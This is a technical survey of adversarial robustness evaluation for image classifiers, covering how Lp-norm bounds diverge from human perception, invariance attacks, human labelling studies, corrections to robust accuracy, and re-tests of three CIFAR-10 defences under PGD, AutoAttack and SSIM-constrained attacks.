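A 28 × 28 pixel image in MNIST format shows the digit 1 as a white bar, two pixels wide and 20 tall, on a black background. Moving the bar one pixel to the right turns 20 white pixels black on its left and 20 black pixels white on its right. Adding a white stroke six pixels wide and two tall at the top left of the bar turns the 1 into a 7. Fading the image moves every pixel by 0.1 towards grey.

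| Change | What a person reads | L_0 | L_1 | L_2 | L_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by one pixel | 1 | 40 | 40 | 6.32 | 1 |
| Added stroke | 7 | 12 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 |
| Fade by 0.1 | 1 | 784 | 78.4 | 2.80 | 0.1 |

The stroke is smaller than the shift in three of the four norms and equal to it in L_infinity. So no bound on perturbation size in any of these norms includes the shifted 1 but excludes the 7.

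The same thing happens with photographs. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) describes two 32 × 32 pictures, a dog and a horse, that become adversarial examples when slightly shifted or rotated. A network takes the dog for a cat and the horse for a truck, while a person sees hardly any difference. The original and altered pictures are at least 15.83 apart in L_2 and 0.87 in L_infinity, about 30 times the bounds that leaderboards use.

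The opposite failure requires only a change in the right place. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of removing a few important edges from an image. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) pasted a pineapple over a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph, a change with an L_2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm is imperceptible in that photograph.

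Attacks on real defences also produce such mismatches. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) shows two attacked photographs with the same L_infinity change of 16/255. The change is easy to see in a mountain scene but invisible in a picture of a koala. Switching to L_2 would not help, because the koala picture has the larger L_2 change.

### What people see when the norm stays the same

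Sharif and colleagues tested this on 399 people in the United States, in three online studies, one each for L_0, L_2 and L_infinity. Each participant labelled 25 small images by choosing from ten classes. One group saw unaltered images. Another saw images altered by an attack designed to fool a neural network but not people. A third saw images with changes of about the same norm, designed to mislead both the network and people. The networks were ones that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained.

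For L_0, a team member edited 75 MNIST digits by hand in a photo editor. For the other two norms, the team altered 100 CIFAR-10 images using a form of gradient descent. They steered it towards high SSIM (structural similarity to the original) for images that only had to fool the network, and towards low SSIM for images that had to fool people too. The table shows the share of answers that matched the original label.

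| Norm and data | Size of change | Unaltered | Aimed at the network only | Aimed at people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L_2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L_infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In each row, participants gave very different answers for images about equally far from their originals. Those who saw the hand-edited digits were nearly as confident as those who saw the originals, so they were reading a different digit rather than guessing at an unclear one.

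The sizes are large by today's standards, though. An L_2 change of 6 is twelve times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and 0.1 in L_infinity is about 25/255, three times the usual limit. The study therefore doesn't show that labels change inside the balls that leaderboards use, and Sharif and colleagues say that smaller thresholds might prevent attacks from fooling people. They also warn against concluding that published attacks were visible. The data on attacks aimed only at the network mostly supports their warning, since these attacks had little effect on people's accuracy in L_0 and L_2, but they reduced it by 12 points in L_infinity.

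### Whether some norm comes close enough

A different p might match human vision better than the usual ones. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, found a way to test all values of p at once. Suppose an alteration changes s colour values, each by the same amount a. Its norm is then

(s · aᵖ)^(1/p) = a · s^(1/p)

If people notice a change to an image once the change's p-norm passes some threshold for that image, two changes with the same s should become noticeable at the same a, whatever p is.

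Sen and colleagues showed 68 people photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and asked them to increase an alteration step by step until they could just see it. They analysed the responses of the 42 who passed every attention check. On the cat, people noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at a median of a = 62 (out of 255), but noticed a change to 288 red values around the eyes at a median of 37. This difference rules out every p-norm as an exact model of what people notice. On the panda, people noticed a change to a central square at a median of 6 and a change to the whole picture at 9.5, even though the change to the square was smaller in every norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that people noticed the edge of the square.

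Some norms still approximate perceived difference better than others. Sen and colleagues computed each candidate distance for all the just-noticeable images and looked for the one that varied least. This was the 3-norm, which did better than SSIM and distances based on a neural network's last hidden layer. The result is modest support for pixel norms, since it rests on three photographs and on a choice about how to put measures with different units on one scale.

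Further evidence against norms comes from *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019). Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues collected human ratings of how faithful attacked images look, and concluded that L_p norms do not correlate with human judgement. Other measures are not automatically better. Sharif and colleagues found a higher SSIM between pictures of two different animals (0.89) than between one of those pictures and a noisy copy of itself (0.77). The perceptibility study in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) is more encouraging for distances computed from a network's internal activations.

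A noticeable change can also leave the label intact, since a cat under visible noise is still a cat. Sen and colleagues' thresholds matter for an attacker who must get past a human inspector, but robust accuracy depends on whether the label still holds, which is usually a weaker requirement than going unnoticed.

In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026) varied p from 1 to 2 in attacks on nine network architectures and four datasets. They set the perturbation size separately for each p so that every attack cut accuracy to a third of its clean value. They then measured how concentrated each alteration was in a few pixels and how smooth it was, for example by how little blurring changed it. Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about 1.4, while concentration fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. The best compromise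 between the two was at p between 1.3 and 1.5, rather than at either of the standard choices, 1 and 2.

Nobody rated those images, so we can only guess that people would find them less noticeable. Sen and colleagues' best value of 3 is outside the range. Eilers and colleagues also found that attacks with p near 1 had to alter a larger share of the pixels after a network was adversarially trained. So the look of an attacked image depends on the defence as well as the norm.

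### Invariance attacks

An invariance attack is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example: a small change alters the true label while the model's answer stays the same. In symbols, with f for the model's answer and O for the answer people give:

| Type | Model | People | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) | O(x + δ) = O(x) | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε |
| Invariance attack | f(x + δ) = f(x) | O(x + δ) ≠ O(x) | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε |

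Tramèr and colleagues add that people must still recognise the altered image as some class, so that wrecking the picture doesn't count.

The white bar illustrates their argument that a norm-based defence cannot avoid both failures. In L_2, the 7 is 3.46 from the original and the shifted 1 is 6.32. If training makes a model give the same answer for every image within 6.32 of the original, the model withstands the shift but classifies the 7 as a 1. If the protection ends below 3.46, the model may classify the 7 correctly, but it has no protection against the shift.

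A better distance would ease the conflict, but they prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a distance always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, a classifier would need only one labelled example per class and could give any picture the label of the nearest example.

To measure the problem, the researchers altered MNIST digits without using any model. For each digit, their program searched the training images of other classes for a near match, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then altered the digit to resemble that image as closely as the norm bound allowed. One researcher also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

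With an L_infinity limit of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and the hand edits on 26%. At 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% and the hand edits on 88%. The L_0 version succeeded on 55%, changing about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

They then compared several classifiers on the digits that people had relabelled. The defences ABS and Binary-ABS compare the input with a learned model of each digit, and Binary-ABS first turns every pixel black or white. Robust accuracy is scored, as usual, against the original labels.

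| Classifier | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Matches people's new labels at 0.3 | Matches people's new labels at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 0% | 14% | 18% |
| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 92% | 7% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 60% | 0% | 8% |

The two classifiers with high robust accuracy at 0.3 got every relabelled digit wrong. There were only a few dozen such digits, so the percentages are coarse, but a larger set of adversarially trained networks showed the same trend. Networks trained against larger image changes matched people's answers less often, and even those trained against changes below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network.

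A mathematical guarantee doesn't help either. One defence has a proven accuracy of at least 87% within a bound of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues found that it matched people's labels on 63% of the program's images and 12% of the hand-edited ones. People had given new labels to 37% and 88% of those images, respectively, so a model that never changed its answer would score about the same. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model keeps the original label even on images where that label is now wrong.

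A classifier can therefore score higher in a large ball while agreeing less with people. One that always gave the same answer as people would change its answer on 88% of the hand-edited digits at 0.4, and a standard test would count each change as an error. Its robust accuracy would be at most about 12%, so a ranking by robust accuracy at this size would put it below Binary-ABS, at 60%, and the certified defence, at 87%.

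The undefended network is still not a good choice, because ordinary attacks reduce its accuracy to zero. An attacker who can use both kinds of change defeats all of these models.

Ordinary test sets do not reveal the problem because they contain few images of the relevant kind. MNIST digits are centred and upright, so crude clues work well on them. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting the pixels brighter than mid-grey. This count predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST and still works after changes of 0.4, but people do not recognise an 8 that way. Rotating and shifting the digits during training made such clues less useful and brought the networks closer to people's labels. The networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one on these images.

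MNIST is an extreme case. Defences can withstand perturbations of 0.3 or 0.4 only because its digits are nearly pure black and white. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only dataset on which anyone had trained strongly robust models. For photographs, we need to check how far the usual perturbation sizes are from those that change the label.

### Where labels start to change in photographs

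Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, sort L_infinity perturbation sizes for CIFAR-10 into three ranges. At 8/255, attacked images look like the originals. At 16/255, some begin to resemble another class, and at 32/255, many would get a different label. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they put the largest invisible change at 4/255. They base these boundaries on example images and report no count of human labels, so the boundaries are rough.

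They also observe that smaller perturbations are enough to change the label of low-contrast pictures than of high-contrast ones, so a single limit is too generous for some images and too strict for others. They add that attacks on an ordinary network produce what looks like noise, while attacks on an adversarially trained one tend to draw features of another class, because faint patterns no longer affect that network's prediction and the attack has to alter something visible.

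Addepalli and colleagues also found that raising the perturbation size in standard adversarial training from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced clean accuracy from 81.12% to 64.93%. They attribute the drop to the network having to learn to answer "frog" for pictures that now look partly like a deer.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) give the strongest evidence that attacks on robust networks produce changes people can see. They altered photographs of animals by up to 30 in L_2 norm and showed each result for a fifth of a second to 119 people, who chose among nine categories. Changes generated from an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers, but with changes generated from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. In another experiment, the attack targeted a particular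 category, and people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

Gaziv and colleagues call these changes small because random noise of the same length doesn't change people's answers, and because two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. But the changes are large by the standards of robustness testing. An L_2 length of 30 is ten times the standard ImageNet size of 3.0, and is equivalent to changing each of an image's 150,528 colour values by about 20/255. People also needed about twice as large a change as the robust networks did for the same loss of accuracy. So there is a range of sizes in which the network fails and people don't, and a robustness test is informative in that range.

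The best evidence at the standard CIFAR-10 perturbation size of 8/255 comes from a labelling study by Bartoldson and colleagues, who judged 727 attacked images invalid. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one of the three human labellers gave it with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the human labellers chose the same wrong label.

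If people correctly labelled every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues separately extrapolated from their training runs and found that network accuracy levels off near 90%, however much computing power is used for training. The match may be partly coincidence, but both estimates suggest that 100% is not a realistic target for this benchmark.

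This seems to contradict Addepalli and colleagues, who regard 8/255 as safe. The difference is probably due in part to Bartoldson and colleagues' network being much more robust (73.71% under AutoAttack, against 58.04% for the best network in the 2022 paper), which leaves the attack fewer invisible ways to succeed. Some of the 727 images may also have been hard to label before they were altered. In Sharif and colleagues' studies, people mislabelled 7% to 9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures.

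### Choosing the largest size to test

A safe size for one defence can therefore be too large for another, and it has to come from human labels for the particular defences under comparison. The studies above suggest a procedure:

1. Pick a range of sizes, such as 4/255, 8/255, 12/255, 16/255 and 24/255, and draw one random sample of test images.
2. Attack the whole sample at every size, separately for each defence, with the strongest attack available. Keep the images on which the attack failed as well as those on which it succeeded.
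3. Mix the results with unaltered images and show them to people who know neither the original label nor the defence nor the size. Nobody should see two versions of the same picture. Offer all the classes and a "cannot tell" option.
4. Call an image valid if most labellers choose the original label. Tramèr and colleagues' threshold of 70% is a reasonable default.
5. For each defence and size, compare the share of valid images with the share among unaltered ones.
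6. Stop at the largest size where the difference stays within a tolerance set in advance, for every defence. Beyond that size, either report nothing or discard the invalid images and say so.

Keeping the failed attacks in step 2 matters because they can reveal errors caused by invariance. If an attack changes a picture of a frog into one of a deer and the model still answers "frog", the test scores the answer as correct, although people would call it an error. Bartoldson and colleagues labelled only the images that fooled their network, so their study could not detect such cases.

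The tolerance depends on how close the defences are. If two differ by two points, letting the share of valid images fall by five points could decide their order. The sample also has to be large enough. With 200 images, 95% of them valid, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and reducing it to half a point takes about 2,000 images.

Labelling is cheap compared with training a robust network. Testing three defences at five sizes, with 200 images each time and five labels per image, takes 15,000 labels. Sharif and colleagues paid participants a dollar for 25 labels in 2018. At that rate, the full set would cost about $600 before fees.

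Using one perturbation limit for every image excludes some valid ones, because a high-contrast picture may keep its label at 16/255 when a low-contrast one has lost it at 8/255. Sharif and colleagues considered giving each image its own limit, but there was no automatic way to set it. At 16/255, Addepalli and colleagues instead test with attacks that use no gradients, which tend to leave the label intact. These attacks are weaker, so the measured accuracy may be too high.

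### Correcting robust accuracy for invalid images

Suppose a test uses N images, the model is right on C of them after the attack, and people judge I of the images that fooled it to be invalid. The simplest correction leaves those images out:

corrected robust accuracy = C / (N − I)

This is how Bartoldson and colleagues arrived at 79.49% for their network: 7,371 / (10,000 − 727).

The formula assumes that the network would have done as well on the discarded images as on the rest. This may not be true, because an attack returns only one altered image per original, and the ball may contain a different alteration that fools the network and keeps the label. The true figure is therefore between 73.71%, if such an alteration exists for all 727 images, and (7,371 + 727) / 10,000 = 80.98%, if it exists for none and the network is robust on all of them. The corrected value is near the top of this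 range.

Invalid images among the network's successes pull the other way. If J of the C successes are on images that people would relabel, they should go too:

corrected robust accuracy = (C − J) / (N − I − J)

If 5% of the 7,371 successes were of this kind, J would be 369 and the result would be 7,002 / 8,904 = 78.64%. A stricter tester would keep those images and count them as errors, since the model gave an answer that people reject.

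The correction can change a ranking. Take two hypothetical defences, each tested on 1,000 images, and assume that all the images they got right are valid:

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the attack | 600 | 590 |
| Fooled by an invalid image | 40 | 100 |
| Robust accuracy | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| With invalid images left out | 62.5% | 65.6% |
| Possible range | 60.0–64.0% | 59.0–69.0% |

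A leads before the correction and B leads after it, but the ranges overlap, so neither ranking is reliable. The two scores are also no longer based on the same test set, because some images were left out.

A second attack on the discarded images can settle the matter. It should look for an alteration that fools the model and keeps the label, for example at a smaller size. Addepalli and colleagues generate such images during training by maximising the model's loss minus a penalty for perceptual distance:

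loss(x + δ, y) − λ · LPIPS(x, x + δ)

A larger λ keeps the new image looking closer to the original. People also need to label the new images. Suppose the second attack finds a valid adversarial example for 30 of A's 40 images and 40 of B's 100. The scores over all 1,000 images are then 61.0% for A and 65.0% for B, so B is ahead. If the attack instead succeeds on 90 of B's images, B drops to 60.0% and A keeps its lead.

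## Re-testing three defences with larger changes and an image-quality limit

People can judge which attacked images are still valid, but an attack cannot consult them at every step of its search, so a formula that scores image quality can stand in for them. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, used SSIM in this way to re-test three CIFAR-10 defences, after first raising the L_infinity limit from 8/255 to 20/255. Feature scattering did far better than the other two under PGD at every size. However, it ranks last at 8/255 under a stronger attack, which makes the study a useful example for learning to tell a weak attack from a wrong threat model.

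### PGD at four sizes

All three defences are forms of adversarial training at 8/255. Madry and colleagues trained the Madry network on images made by a seven-step PGD attack. Free, a method from 2019, avoids the extra computation of generating those images. Feature scattering, from Zhang and Wang's *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (2019), generates its training images without using their labels.

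Hameed and György attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD, using two losses. One was the usual cross-entropy. The other was the CW loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, which is the highest score for any wrong label minus the score for the right one. The table gives each network's accuracy under attack, in percent.

| Perturbation size | Madry, cross-entropy | Madry, CW | Free, cross-entropy | Free, CW | Feature scattering, cross-entropy | Feature scattering, CW |
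|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.25 | 87.25 | 86.05 | 86.05 | 89.98 | 89.98 |
| 8/255 | 45.86 | 47.01 | 47.04 | 47.23 | 70.81 | 59.63 |
| 12/255 | 28.68 | 30.22 | 27.52 | 28.31 | 67.52 | 54.53 |
| 16/255 | 19.69 | 20.41 | 15.63 | 16.24 | 64.64 | 50.62 |
| 20/255 | 14.46 | 14.53 | 8.39 | 8.70 | 61.55 | 47.01 |

The ranking of Madry and Free seems to reverse as the perturbation size increases. Free is 1.2 points more accurate than Madry at 8/255 under cross-entropy and 6.1 points less accurate at 20/255. Feature scattering is at least 12 points more accurate than both at every size, and at 20/255 its accuracy is more than three times Madry's.

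Some of these gaps are small enough to be chance. If two accuracies near 46% were measured on separate samples of 10,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, their difference would have a standard error of 0.7 points, so a gap below about 1.4 points could easily be noise. Both networks were tested on the same images, which lowers the threshold somewhat. Free's lead at 8/255 is below 1.4 points with both losses (1.18 with one and 0.22 with the other). Madry's lead at 12/255 is borderline, but its leads of about 4 points at 16/255 and 6 at 20/255 are well beyond chance. The table is therefore good evidence that Madry does better than Free against large changes under this attack, but poor evidence that Free does better at 8/255.

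Feature scattering's leads are far too large for sampling error to explain. But a weak attack overstates accuracy whether it is run on 100 images or 10,000.

### The same defences under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on all three defences at 8/255. They used the same L_infinity bound as the 8/255 row above, so any lower accuracy must come from a better search for adversarial images within that bound.

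| Defence | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, CW | AutoAttack | Leaderboard rank, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 45.86% | 47.01% | 44.04% | 79 |
| Free | 47.04% | 47.23% | 41.47% | 83 |
| Feature scattering | 70.81% | 59.63% | 36.64% | 88 |

AutoAttack reverses the order that PGD gives with either loss. Feature scattering is 25 points ahead of Madry under PGD with cross-entropy, but 7 points behind under AutoAttack. Both studies used the published Feature scattering network, with the same clean accuracy of 89.98%. Their copies of the other two networks differ by about a tenth of a point in clean accuracy, and Hameed and György trained their own copy of Free. RobustBench still lists these AutoAttack results as the lowest on record for all three defences.

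The apparent crossing between Madry and Free also disappears, since Madry is already 2.6 points ahead at 8/255. Their order under PGD depends on the attack's step size. Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of plain PGD with cross-entropy and several step sizes. Free scored 45.60% and Madry 44.83% with a step of ε/4, but Free fell to 44.45% and Madry scored 44.93% with a step of ε/10.

AutoAttack reduces Feature scattering's accuracy to 36.64% at 8/255. Robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, so it can be at most 36.64% at 12/255, 16/255 and 20/255. The PGD figures for those sizes are 10 to 31 points higher. Feature scattering may still be better than Madry at 20/255, where Madry scores at most 14.46%, but neither study ran an attack strong enough to tell.

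Testing over a range of sizes did not prevent this error. Zhang and Wang had also plotted accuracy against perturbation size, and reported a large lead over Madry across the range. A search that fails at 8/255 because of the network's properties is likely to fail at 20/255 for the same reasons.

### Why PGD did so badly on Feature scattering

Ordinary adversarial training changes each image in the direction that raises the loss for its own label. Zhang and Wang had two objections to this. The change can give the label away, so that the network learns to read the perturbation instead of the picture, and the method ignores how the images in a batch relate to each other. Their alternative works on a whole batch:

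1. Shift every image randomly within the L_infinity ball.
2. Compute the network's features for the original and the shifted images, and let the cost of pairing original i with shifted image j be cᵢⱼ = 1 − (cosine similarity of their features).
3. Find the cheapest way to match the two sets. The matching weights Tᵢⱼ must give every image its full share, and the total cost is D = min over T of Σ Tᵢⱼ · cᵢⱼ.
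4. Change the shifted images by one step of size ε in the direction that increases D.
5. Train the network on the results, with the true labels.

The last step also uses label smoothing, which moves part of the target probability from the right label to the others. Zhang and Wang set it to 0.5, a high value. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) identifies label smoothing as a major cause of overestimated robustness. The CW loss is the difference between two scores, and if one score's gradient is much stronger than the other's, the attack follows the stronger one even when doing so doesn't help. The paper describes an attack that works on the two parts separately. On 6 of 17 defences based on adversarial training, it lowered accuracy by more than 2 points compared with the best earlier single attack. The usual checks for hidden gradients do not detect this imbalance.

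An experiment by Zhang and Wang also suggests that something in their training setup made PGD less effective. They replaced feature scattering with random noise and kept every other setting the same. The resulting network was 29.9% accurate under 20 steps of PGD, while an ordinary network scored 0.0%. With 100 steps, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell to 18.3%. Training on random noise should give little real protection against a directed search at 8/255, so the network probably kept this accuracy mainly because PGD missed adversarial images within that limit.

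The parts of AutoAttack show what kind of search was missing. On Feature scattering, the self-adjusting PGD with cross-entropy left 64.42% accuracy. Croce and Hein's other version of PGD uses their own loss, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Here z_y is the network's score for the right label. The division makes the loss independent of the scale of the scores. With this loss, accuracy dropped to 48.96%. Aiming the attack at nine wrong labels in turn, with a slightly different denominator, lowered it to 37.29%. Aiming lowered accuracy by 11.7 points on Feature scattering, but by only 1.8 on Madry. An attack without a target label can keep moving toward the same wrong label even if a different one is easier to reach.

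### Signs of a weak attack

Much of this was visible without AutoAttack. The table lists several warning signs, with the first two rows based on results from Hameed and György and the rest on results from Croce and Hein.

| Check | Madry | Free | Feature scattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost between 8/255 and 20/255, cross-entropy | 31.4 points | 38.7 points | 9.3 points |
| Gap between cross-entropy and CW at 8/255 | 1.2 points | 0.2 points | 11.2 points |
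| Gain from aiming at specific wrong labels | 1.8 points | 2.9 points | 11.7 points |
| Accuracy under Square Attack, minus accuracy under self-adjusting PGD with cross-entropy | +8.4 points | +8.3 points | −5.3 points |
| Best of three fixed step sizes for PGD, cross-entropy | ε/4 | ε/10 | 2ε |

If accuracy hardly falls as the ball grows, the result is suspicious, because large balls contain images that really do show something else. At 20/255, Hameed and György found that PGD had changed pictures of aeroplanes and deer so that they looked like a frog, a dog or a bird. They made those images against Free, but the ball around a given picture is the same for every defence. If a network loses only 9 points of accuracy in such a ball, either it is remarkably insensitive to real changes or the attack cannot find them.

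A large gap between losses is more direct evidence that an attack has missed adversarial examples. Testers use all the losses to search for the same adversarial examples, so the true robust accuracy cannot depend on which one they pick. If measured accuracy is 71% with one loss and 60% with another, the first attack has certainly missed adversarial examples, and the second may have too.

The negative number in the fourth row means that the random search of Square Attack did better than PGD on Feature scattering. This breaks another rule, since Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack with access to the gradients should beat one without it. The step size in the last row is consistent with this result. A step of 2ε can carry a colour value from one edge of the ball to the other, and Croce and Hein describe PGD with such steps as a kind of informed random search. It works best on networks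 where following the gradient in small steps does not work well.

Carlini and colleagues also advise running an attack with no limit at all. If the attack succeeds less than 100% of the time, it is faulty, however good the defence is.

No single check is reliable. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the result changes. In Zhang and Wang's own tests, going from 20 to 40 steps lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 70.3%, which looks like convergence. They also tried images made against other networks, including a second copy of their defence. Accuracy stayed near 80% or higher, so these black-box attacks were weaker than the white-box ones, as they should be. But there was a warning sign on SVHN, the collection of house numbers, where going from 20 to 100 steps cut Feature scattering's accuracy from 62.9% to 52.0% and its lead over Madry from 15 points to 6.

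### How much effort an attack needs

*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much rankings depend on the number of attack steps. The researchers added a simple classifier to each of 42 pretrained image networks, then ran PGD with 10 steps and with 200, in an L_2 ball of size 0.25. The 200-step attack took 41 hours of GPU time, compared with about 2 for the 10-step attack.

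Survival fell from 60.1% to 8.4% for ViT-B/16, but by only 2 points for DINO ViT-S/16. Of the 42 networks, 17 lost at least 20 points. Survival under the short attack did not predict which networks would lose the most (rank correlation −0.006).

A different quantity from the same short attack did predict it. Take an image for which the right label leads its nearest rival by a margin M. Let L be the largest drop in that margin that the gradient at the original image predicts for the ball. Let D₁ be the drop after one step in the gradient's direction, and D₁₀ the drop after the ten-step attack. Huang and colleagues define:

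λ = M / L, κ = (L − D₁) / L, ρ = (D₁₀ − D₁) / L

The image survives if λ + κ − 1 − ρ is positive. For example, if M = 3, L = 2, D₁ = 1.2 and D₁₀ = 2.6, then λ = 1.5, κ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.7, so the result is 0.2 and the image survives. But the attack gained a lot after its first step, and a longer attack may succeed. The quantity ρ is called the drift. Its median across images had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later collapse, and 0.819 when the study was repeated in L_infinity.

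Ranking networks by drift is useful when a tester can run the long attack on only some of them. The 11 networks with the highest drift were all among the 17 that collapsed. Huang and colleagues also tried choosing 11 networks by survival rate, and only 5 of those collapsed.

Their networks were general-purpose, and the effect is probably smaller for ordinary adversarial training. In Zhang and Wang's tests, the accuracy of Madry's defence fell only from 45.1% to 44.8% between 10 and 100 steps. Changing the attack can also matter more than adding steps. Going from 20 to 100 steps lowered feature scattering's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2 points, whereas the targeted attacks with a different loss lowered it by more than 30. A good test needs both long runs and varied attacks, and Croce and colleagues particularly welcome attacks designed for a specific defence when AutoAttack gives a warning that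 its result may be too high.

### Signs of a wrong threat model

Madry shows the opposite pattern from Feature scattering. Different losses give similar results on it, and at 8/255 its accuracy is only 1.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Its accuracy falls steeply just beyond that limit. If people can still recognise the images there, the 8/255 limit excludes attacks that matter, and a better search within the limit would not have found them. Free is similar, although AutoAttack lowers its accuracy by 5.6 points.

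We can detect a weak attack by comparing its results with those of other attacks on the same set of images. To detect a wrong threat model, we have to check the images themselves for valid ones outside the ball that fool the network, or ones inside it that no longer fit their labels. Checking thousands of images by eye is laborious, so a quality score helps.

### Scoring image quality with SSIM

For greyscale images x and y, Hameed and György compute SSIM as a product of two terms:

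SSIM(x, y) = S₁ · S₂

S₁ = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)

S₂ = (2cov + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)

Here μ is the average pixel value, σ² the variance, and cov the covariance between the two images. S₁ compares brightness, and S₂ compares contrast and structure together. The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. For pixels between 0 and 1, they are 0.01² = 0.0001 and 0.03² = 0.0009. Identical images score 1. For colour images, the score is the average over the three colour channels.

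Take an image of just four pixels: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Its average is 0.5 and its variance is 0.05. Now change every pixel by 0.1, up or down. Every such change has an L_0 of 4, an L_1 of 0.4, an L_2 of 0.2 and an L_infinity of 0.1, but the SSIM depends on the pattern of signs:

| Change | New pixels | S₁ | S₂ | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten (+ + + +) | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.984 | 1 | 0.984 |
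| Raise contrast (− − + +) | 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 | 1 | 0.934 | 0.934 |
| Alternate (+ − + −) | 0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 | 1 | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| Lower contrast (+ + − −) | 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 | 1 | 0.859 | 0.859 |

In the third row, the average is still 0.5, the new variance is 0.04 and the covariance is 0.04, so S₂ = (0.08 + 0.0009) / (0.09 + 0.0009) = 0.890. A limit of SSIM ≥ 0.9 allows the first two changes and forbids the others, which no L_p limit could do. SSIM is designed to score brightening highly. *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (2021), which also uses SSIM to generate attacks, gives a shift in average brightness as an example of a change that has a large L_p distance but leaves the picture looking much the same.

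### Filtering the steps of PGD

The simplest way to use SSIM is to choose among the images PGD already produces. PGD normally returns the image from its last step, but Hameed and György looked at all 20 steps and kept the image with the highest SSIM among those that fooled the network. This helps because PGD keeps increasing the loss after the network misclassifies the image, and the extra changes can damage the picture for no benefit.

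With a minimum SSIM of 0.8, filtering raised the attack's success rate by about 6 to 11 points across the defences. With a minimum of 0.7, the filtered attack succeeded nearly as often as PGD with no quality requirement. Hameed reports in the doctoral thesis behind this work, *New quality measures for adversarial attacks with applications to secure communication*, that training on filtered attacks also made networks considerably better at withstanding large changes.

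Filtering can only select from the images PGD produces. PGD does not optimise for high SSIM, and filtering does not fix its weaknesses on networks like Feature scattering. A proper test needs an attack that searches for adversarial images of good quality.

### Attacking under an SSIM limit

Hameed and György start from a loss that reaches zero as soon as the network is wrong:

ℓ(δ) = c · max(0, score of the right label − highest other score)

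They want to minimise ℓ while keeping SSIM(x, x + δ) above a limit. This is awkward because the product S₁ · S₂ does not behave well under gradient methods. Each factor is easier to handle alone. Both can be written as 1 minus a normalised squared difference:

S₁ = 1 − (μₓ − μᵧ)² / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)

S₂ = 1 − (average squared difference after subtracting each image's mean) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)

Within a suitable region, the images that satisfy a limit on one factor form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays in the set. The attack therefore limits each factor separately, with S₁ ≥ ζ₁ and S₂ ≥ ζ₂. For CIFAR-10, both limits were 0.99, which guarantees an SSIM of at least 0.98. Together they are slightly stricter than a single SSIM limit of 0.98. For example, an image with S₁ = 1 and S₂ = 0.985 has an SSIM of 0.985 but breaks the second limit.

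The limits enter the objective as penalties with adjustable weights, a construction known as a Lagrangian:

L(δ, λ) = ℓ(δ) + λ₁(ζ₁ − S₁) + λ₂(ζ₂ − S₂) + two terms that keep the image in the suitable region

One of the extra terms never matters for valid pixel values. The other stops the attack from producing something like a photographic negative, in which bright areas become dark and dark areas bright. The attack then repeats these steps:

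1. Change δ by a small step that lowers L.
2. Clip the image to the valid range of pixel values.
3. Raise the weight of every limit that the image violates and lower the weight of every limit that it satisfies, but never below zero.

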